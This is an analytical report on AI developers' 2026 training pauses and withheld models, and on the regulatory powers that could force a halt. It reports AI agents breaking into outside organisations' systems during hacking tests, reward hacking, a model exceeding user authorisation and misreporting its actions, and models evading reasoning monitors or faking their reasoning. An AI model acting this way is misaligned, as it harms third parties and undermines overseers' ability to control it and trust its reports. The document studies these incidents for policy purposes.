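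| An OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot | 20 September | 25 September |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. The company found this evidence within two days of starting to look, although it had been in its files for up to three months. Until then, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but a poor way to find a rare event that matters even if it happens once.

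Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, so it might never have been discovered without the review.

OpenAI's record is worse in one respect, because some of its staff had seen the warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents had disrupted one of its services, but the leaders in charge did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. They fixed the immediate problems and let the hacking evaluations resume. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within about a week.

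In the Australian case, OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government 30 days later. The authorities there said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Google disclosed its incidents in response to an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. That doesn't show when Google first knew about them, so the four months between May and September may include a long delay in finding the incidents, in disclosing them, or both.

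Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. By the spring, automated checks were flagging problems faster than staff could deal with them. Better detection would not have helped much at that point unless Anthropic also hired more reviewers or slowed the supply of new environments.

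### Whether outsiders had to suffer first

Evaluators deserve some credit for the summer's pauses. The break-ins happened during tests, and the records of those tests let the companies reconstruct what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote new tests based on the failures. Without such intensive testing, the same tendencies might have appeared later, in more capable models doing real work.

But the tests exposed the danger by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic had set them up to measure hacking ability, and in doing so had put other people's computers at risk. Their tests of behaviour should have revealed the danger beforehand but had not. Anthropic later acknowledged that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that the most worrying behaviour was still hard to identify in advance.

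A harsher interpretation is that the companies acted only after outsiders had been harmed and someone had made it public. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, also reports that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened. Anthropic then looked for its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one.

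A break-in gives a company stronger reasons to act than an evaluation score does. Staff can argue for weeks about whether a score crosses a threshold, as they did over biology, but nobody could dispute that the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. The victims can also complain, sue or talk to journalists. But if a company waits for an incident before becoming more cautious, the harm has already happened. Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data, and the next victim might lose much more.

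Some of Anthropic's decisions count against the harsher interpretation. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Anthropic did all this before it knew of any break-in. However, it disclosed the rollback and the freeze only in August, when it had reason to show that it had been careful, and neither was a long halt in training.

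OpenAI's September pause is stronger evidence, because OpenAI stopped training for 11 days even though the incident, an agent's brief contact with a chatbot, apparently harmed nobody. In late May, OpenAI had let training continue when its staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the two decisions and probably explains much of the difference, though by September OpenAI also had more capable models, better monitoring and many more people watching what it did.

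## Models held back in late 2026

On 28 September 2026, three days before it ended its training pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had done badly on OpenAI's own behaviour tests. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that his company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its safeguards weren't good enough. Both decisions went further than the usual response to a worrying result, which was to add safeguards and release the model.

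### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had meant to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, to handle complex tasks with little human help. In The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. But Jain says it fell short on staying within what the user had authorised and on telling the user what work it had done.

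According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes went ahead with projects without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It also did not always accurately disclose which actions it had taken. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

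Jain described a trade-off. Training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks can also teach it to get around obstacles, including limits that the user set on purpose. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for the Hugging Face break-in. By September the company had good reason to distrust a model that was more persistent and less careful about permission.

Jain's quoted remarks include no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model did. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that it failed fairly narrowly. If so, the decision to hold it back is more impressive, because a company looking for a reason to launch could probably have found one.

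Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. OpenAI planned to find the root cause of the problems and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. It therefore lost a product launch and some of the training that followed pretraining, but kept the base model, which is usually very expensive to produce.

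OpenAI also had another model to sell. The day after it confirmed the cancellation, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model that it said nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on coding and professional work at a fifth of the price. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives Sol's results on two behaviour tests, alongside those of the two models already on sale.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
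|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol still tried to get around warnings in nearly a quarter of cases, but it was far better than the model it replaced. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the model it would have replaced, at least on scope and honesty. OpenAI may have been asking whether each new model behaved better than the last. That is a sensible minimum, but it would let a company release a bad model as long as its predecessor was worse.

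### The next Astra

The hold on the flagship lasted 50 days, during which customers could use GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects.

According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The fault may have been much smaller this time, and OpenAI may have judged that better behaviour elsewhere made up for it. But the release shows that doing worse than GPT-6 Astra on honest reporting did not by itself stop a launch.

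The new model also reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement under OpenAI's framework, the first model OpenAI had released outside the company to do so. It was at the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring, stronger containment for its internal work and tighter limits on who could use the model for hacking.

Misleading reports matter more when a model is this useful for research. The system card describes the risk that a model alters test results or misleads researchers about an experiment, and that the error then affects the safety measures for later models. Leaving out a known obstacle isn't sabotage, but researchers who rely on a model need to know what didn't work.

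The scores may be less reliable than they were. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, and so reads a similar score on a newer model as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. A similar score could also mean that the new model behaves about as well as the old one. But if a developer uses reinforcement learning to correct bad behaviour and then tests for the same behaviour, the model may have learned to pass the test rather than to behave well.

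### Why bad behaviour stopped a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after declaring that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in a test, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had crossed a further capability threshold. In these three decisions, capability thresholds influenced the safeguards but did not stop a release.

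OpenAI's framework doesn't seem to have required this, because its thresholds concern capabilities. OpenAI therefore acted on its own standard, which outsiders had not seen.

One explanation is that a model's own bad behaviour hurts the developer's customers, whereas misuse mostly hurts other people. If a model goes beyond what a customer authorised and then misdescribes what it did, the customer will complain or leave. The developer therefore bears more of the loss from bad behaviour than from misuse, so its commercial interest is closer to the public's. Even a company that cared only about profit would then be more likely to hold back a release because of a behaviour test than because of a capability test.

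Having GPT-6.1 Sol available also made the decision easier. OpenAI could still offer customers a new model at its developer conference, and in one coding test, Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. A company whose only new model had failed would have found it harder to wait.

Although the hold was real, all of this suggests that OpenAI's decision is weak evidence of what it would do if a model behaved perfectly for customers but was dangerous to everyone else.

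### Anthropic's three measures

In his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei described three separate delays at Anthropic, which press accounts often merge. In the CyberScoop report *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) opens by describing a paused release that gives researchers six more weeks to strengthen safeguards, but the six-week delay applied to the training of a later model. Johnson also quotes the passage about the other two delays, which makes the difference clear.

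| What Anthropic held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models need | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls | Not given |
| Pretraining of its next model | It wanted more time for security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

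The release was paused because Anthropic had tested its safeguard classifiers and found them inadequate. That reason applied whether or not a model had crossed a published threshold. A model's capabilities still mattered, because a more capable model needs better classifiers.

Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily did roughly what the promise would have required. Karnofsky had argued that a company could behave responsibly without a firm commitment to pause, and the release pause is some evidence for this. But Anthropic can end the pause on its own authority, whereas under the old policy it would have had to change or break a public rule.

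It is hard to know how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. Amodei wrote that the pause had delayed some model launches, but in that passage he didn't name the models and dated the pause only as "recently". Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 earlier in November, so the pause either began after those releases or applied only to stronger models.

The internal delay is unusual because it limited use by Anthropic's own staff while testing continued. Most safety measures in the industry apply to customers, while the company goes on using the model for its research. Some of Anthropic's staff evidently kept access, since only "full" internal use was delayed, and they may have included the people whose work the model helped most. Still, Anthropic is trying to speed up its research, so it gave something up by keeping its best tool from most of its researchers.

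### What the training delay was for

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. Nor can it have been a response to a test of the delayed model, which did not yet exist. Tests of earlier models may have influenced him, but the delay is better evidence that Anthropic will slow down to prepare than that it would stop because of an evaluation result.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal. It was also replacing outside software with its own, improving its training data and environments, and checking, before adopting major new training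 methods, whether they would make models harder to monitor.

Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered this number typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The number doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious, but it helps explain why he wanted better protection before the company made a model that would be more valuable to steal.

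Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Anthropic could lose less than six weeks, because it may use the idle computers for other experiments, and the staff it has moved may solve problems that would have delayed the model later.

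Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Many voluntary delays lack such a condition for starting. But outsiders cannot use the condition to object, because only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied with its progress.

The same was true of every decision described so far. OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet and later judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had met it. Anthropic set the standard for its classifiers, measured them against it and will decide when they have improved enough. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture what it calls employee-like access, so these evaluators may be able to see how it makes such decisions, but they don't make them.

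Amodei still opposes a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the essay does not explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects he would notice if this were false. The objection is serious because Anthropic's main condition for stopping is a change in its own beliefs.

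### Models that staff think should never be released

Six days before the essay appeared, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be sold safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

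The sources gave two main reasons. More capable models find more ways to cheat for training rewards, including by getting around safety measures. The models have also become harder to watch, because some of the most advanced internal ones reportedly hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the monitor.

Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted them to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the issue feared executives would put profits first.

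Two dozen sources is a lot for an account like this, but the companies employ thousands of people. Those who talk to a journalist may also be more worried than their colleagues, and nobody outside the companies can examine the tests they described. However, some of what they said matches the public evidence. OpenAI had admitted that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could evade monitoring of their reasoning in some tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra had misreported its actions.

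OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the release of models. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models, and that it might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also mentioned the delay to pretraining.

Anthropic is right about internal use. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had never been on sale. A model that stays inside a company can still escape, deceive the people who use it, or help train a successor with the same faults, and thieves can still steal its weights. Keeping the model from the public prevents misuse by customers but does little about the dangers that most worried the Axios sources.

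Never releasing such models would create another problem. Customers and independent researchers can find faults that the developer missed in a released model, but not in an internal one. The developer could meanwhile use the internal model to speed up its own research and move further ahead of what the public can see. Jain's explanation for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra is a little worrying because it leaves room for a lower bar inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe internally too, but that it has an extremely high bar for models it ships to users.

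Anthropic's limit on the internal use of one model is therefore a better response to this danger than a release pause alone, although it isn't clear how strict the limit was.

### Whether rivals slowed down

The leading companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol in November. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October, before Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

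This was after most of their leaders had endorsed a slower pace. Amodei had called for one in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. OpenAI also copied Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. A promise of access is much easier to copy than a delay, because access doesn't give customers a reason to go to a competitor.

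OpenAI's behaviour was mixed rather than hypocritical. It stopped training for 11 days and cancelled a flagship release, but then returned with a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still acted as if they were in a race. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI launched the model days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI promoted it partly by saying that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

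The press reports of 30 November mention no rival that had agreed to match Anthropic's training delay, but they appeared within hours of the essay. A competitor could take weeks to decide and might keep its decision private. Chinese developers seem less likely to follow. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

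If rivals don't slow down, Anthropic's delay will reduce the danger from its own next model but may do little to slow frontier AI development. The delay could still be worthwhile, since a badly secured or badly aligned model is dangerous even if other companies have one too. But Anthropic would be accepting a disadvantage that it gave as a reason for abandoning its old promise to pause.

### Publicity, competition and real costs

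Delays like these can also be good for business. Alberto reports that reactions to Amodei's September essay included the suspicion that it was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people had long accused the company of hype and trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, which makes the suspicion easy to understand. If investors had thought the delay was a serious sacrifice, one might expect the shares to have fallen.

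But a rise on one day can have many causes, and AI shares had recently been falling sharply. Anthropic's spokesperson had also mentioned a pretraining delay six days earlier, so part of the news was already public. The timing also doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, that the announcement was designed to help sell Anthropic's shares. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, 11 days before the essay, and had already raised its $81 billion.

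The theory fits GPT-6.1 Astra even less well. A claim that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking may attract customers, but few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, Altman had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, so OpenAI had no imminent offering to promote. It was still seeking private investment and may have hoped to look responsible after a summer of break-ins, but admitting that its planned flagship was less trustworthy than the old one was an awkward way to do so.

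A subtler suspicion is that calls for a slowdown serve the leading companies' competitive interests. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier, and that other companies will find it hard to catch up. If everybody slowed down, the two leaders would keep their positions and spend less on competing. This gives them a reason to call for a general slowdown, but doesn't give either of them much reason to slow down alone.

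Amodei openly wants the publicity to influence other companies. His theory, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is that if one company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers will favour that company and competitors will copy the practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. On this theory, a delay does less good if nobody hears about it, so evidence that Anthropic sought attention can't settle whether it was sincere.

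Mowshowitz accepts that this kind of pressure exists but points out that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a race to build more powerful AI. He considers its record mixed, since it has sometimes done the right thing despite the downsides and sometimes not. If the practices that spread are inadequate and the competition is fierce, their benefit may not outweigh the harm from the race.

What the companies gave up by delaying would be better evidence than anyone's motives. Outsiders know the month in which OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra and the date it released the replacement, so they can tell that it went without a new flagship for about seven weeks. They don't know which models Anthropic's release pause affected or when those models were originally due to launch. Amodei could answer much of the suspicion by publishing those details, or by letting the evaluators inside Anthropic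 confirm what it held back and for how long.

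## Laws and agreements that could force a stop

Developers themselves decided on every halt described so far except one. An American government order in June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Alfour complained that no rule makes a company act on a bad test result. More exactly, if a test shows that a new model could cause severe harm and its developer wants to go ahead anyway, several laws now in force would require the developer to tell someone, but hardly any would let that person stop the developer.

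### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Frontier models passed that level years ago.

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

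Since then the Commission has been able to act in stages. It can demand documents. If these aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and can ask for access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

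The European Commission can order a frontier model off the European market because of a test result. It has had this power for only four months and does not appear to have publicly used anything stronger than a request for information.

The power has two important limits. First, the Act does not make developers wait for approval before a release, so the Commission may still be collecting documents when the model goes on sale. The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before ordering anything, which is fair to the developer but slow. Second, the Act mostly concerns models that a developer puts on the European market. It largely exempts earlier research and testing, so the Commission has little power over a model that a Californian company trains and uses only internally, such as the one most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

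The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further on paper. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show how they will meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, which can mean withholding or withdrawing the model. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

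This is an if-then commitment overseen by a regulator. Each developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its safety framework, but it must give the framework to the AI Office, which can object. A company that ignored its own criteria would struggle to argue that it had met its duty under the Act.

GPT-6 Astra would have been a natural first case for the Commission's powers. OpenAI began releasing the model a month after those powers took effect, and the UK AI Security Institute published its worrying results before the end of September. If OpenAI was offering the model in Europe, the Commission could have asked for the evidence behind the model's safeguards and then tested them itself.

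### American states: publish, report, audit

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

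SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, but it doesn't allow California to block a model. If a company's framework commits it to halt at a certain threshold and the company continues anyway, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

The company can avoid this by promising less. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with reasons, within 30 days. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep a legal filing apart from a policy it revises several times a year. Even so, California may not be able to enforce the promises people argue about.

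New York nearly enacted a ban on unsafe releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the text with language from California's SB 53, a change that would remove the higher penalties and key measures on potentially harmful models. A week later, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) described SB 53 as effectively about to become New York's law too.

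The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 does not contain the ban. It is somewhat stricter than California's law in other ways, since a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In both states, legislators voted to make developers hold back dangerous models, and the governor removed the requirement. This is the best evidence for Alfour's complaint about missing rules, but it also counts against his explanation of why they are missing, because campaigners did persuade two legislatures.

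Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028. These can show whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own procedures, and executives who expect an audit may behave better. But the leading companies each released several models in the autumn of 2026, so an annual audit would reach most such models after customers had been using them for months, and sometimes after the developer had replaced them.

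Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Instead of penalising developers without a certificate, the bill would have given those with one a defence against some lawsuits over harm. A certifier could have refused a dangerous model, but the developer could still have released it without that defence. The plan also carried a risk, absent from ordinary audits, that developers would look for the certifier that was easiest to satisfy.

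The size of the penalties matters too. The highest fines for a hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would be as follows.

| Law | Highest fine | Time the company needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |

A state could charge a company with several violations, and the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit would far outweigh the fine. Even so, the American fines are too small to change a company's decision about a flagship model.

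The state laws may not last in their present form either. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. Transformer called the order possibly unconstitutional and predicted that California and New York would ignore it while the courts decided.

### Government testers without a veto

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but it is not a regulator. It tests models by agreement with their developers. If it gets a bad result, it can tell the developer, brief ministers and other agencies, and publish. It did all of this with Astra, and the release still went ahead. British ministers could ask Parliament for stronger powers, but no official can currently order a developer to hold back a model because of what the institute finds.

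Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mandate that included voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump decided that artificial intelligence should be called super intelligence. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page by its parent agency, NIST, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research, a role that carries no power to forbid anything.

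The rest of the federal testing system is voluntary as well. The Miami Herald reported that in early June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers could choose to give the government access to their models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 4 August the White House had finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking ability. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the scheme. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what score would worry officials or what they would do in response.

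CAISSI has also become a less useful source of public information. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it has stopped releasing its regular safety assessments and has no permanent director. One director lasted a few days in April and the next resigned within months. Its budget is $10 million a year, far below that of the British institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester with no power to block a model depends on people believing its results, so suspicion that politicians decide which results appear could undermine it.

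In October CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around limits its operator set. They also define a near miss. These definitions could help with a problem OpenAI had in the summer, when staff saw agents reaching the internet but did not realise how serious this was.

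Under the practices, a developer should assess the risks before it starts a training run or an evaluation, and should start or resume only when its own leadership is satisfied. OpenAI and Anthropic have already restarted their training on that basis.

### The power Washington did use

The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 within two weeks of the executive order that made testing voluntary. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) calls it the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. Fortune reports that the order was prompted by a warning from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to talk to officials.

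This shows that the American government can take a model away from the public in an afternoon if it wants to. But the power covers only foreign nationals' access, so it would not stop American staff from training a more dangerous model in an American data centre. A developer that could reliably identify its foreign users and employees could also obey such an order and continue serving everyone else.

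An official with this power can act quickly because they don't have to define a threshold or publish the evidence. For the same reason, a government could use it against a company it disliked. This power is the only instrument in this section that has removed a frontier model from sale.

### A pledge and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies mainly promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."

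These promises respond to the summer's break-ins, so they deal with bad behaviour more than with dangerous ability. The accord also has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies comply.

A few days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its stated task is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI, which gives it little basis for telling an American company to stop.

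The accord could matter more later. Regulators may be able to treat a company's broken promise to customers and investors as deception, and a legislature can copy the accord's text into law. For now, a company whose auditor finds a serious fault has to do only what it thinks the accord requires.

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for something these agreements do not provide, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The injunction would cover development as well as releases, so it would reach further than the American laws above, although some press accounts describe it as an attempt to block releases.

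The motion is part of a lawsuit Uthmeier filed in June, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of shooting people at Florida State University. Uthmeier alleges negligence, defective design and deceptive trade practices, among other things. In the motion, he also asks the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from prolonging conversations.

The list of requests includes no capability threshold, and the evidence is mostly accidents and OpenAI's own warnings. The motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and the intrusion in Australia. It also quotes new OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, who saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and cites Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Uthmeier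 wrote that OpenAI had asked the government to tie it to the mast, and that he was answering its cry for help.

If a company's frank admissions can be used as evidence for shutting it down, its lawyers will advise it to make fewer of them. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's promise to pause had put similar pressure on the company's judgements about thresholds.

OpenAI tried to move the case to a federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* doubts that an injunction would apply outside Florida, because the consumer protection law cited in the motion provides for statewide orders. OpenAI doesn't need to train its models in Florida. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported at the end of September that the judge had not yet ruled. OpenAI had already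 paused training voluntarily, and it resumed three days after the motion without the outside approval that Uthmeier wanted.

### Amodei's proposal for a regulator that can say no

Anthropic used to ask governments mainly for transparency, and it supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei changed this position in June 2026 with his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had shown the risks to be real, and that a government agency should be able to stop or reverse a release. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft.

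The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the draft rules that Anthropic published with the essay. Qualified third parties would test models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator.

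Amodei's November essay extends the plan from release to training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its five elements:

- risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with a government power to block models that fail
- evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor
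- safety thresholds that a developer must meet before it goes further

The first and last of these would close the AI Act's gap on internal models. They would also turn the kind of promise Anthropic abandoned in February into a duty for every large developer.

Amodei considered two ways of slowing development. A government could limit the computing power used for AI research, or it could block what ABC News quotes him as calling "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless matching safety measures were in place. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A cap on computing power is easier to check, but it would give careful and careless developers the same allowance.

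He would let states pass stricter laws, and he disagrees with SB 813's approach of protecting companies that follow the rules from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points because he thinks the threat of liability is vital but not enough on its own.

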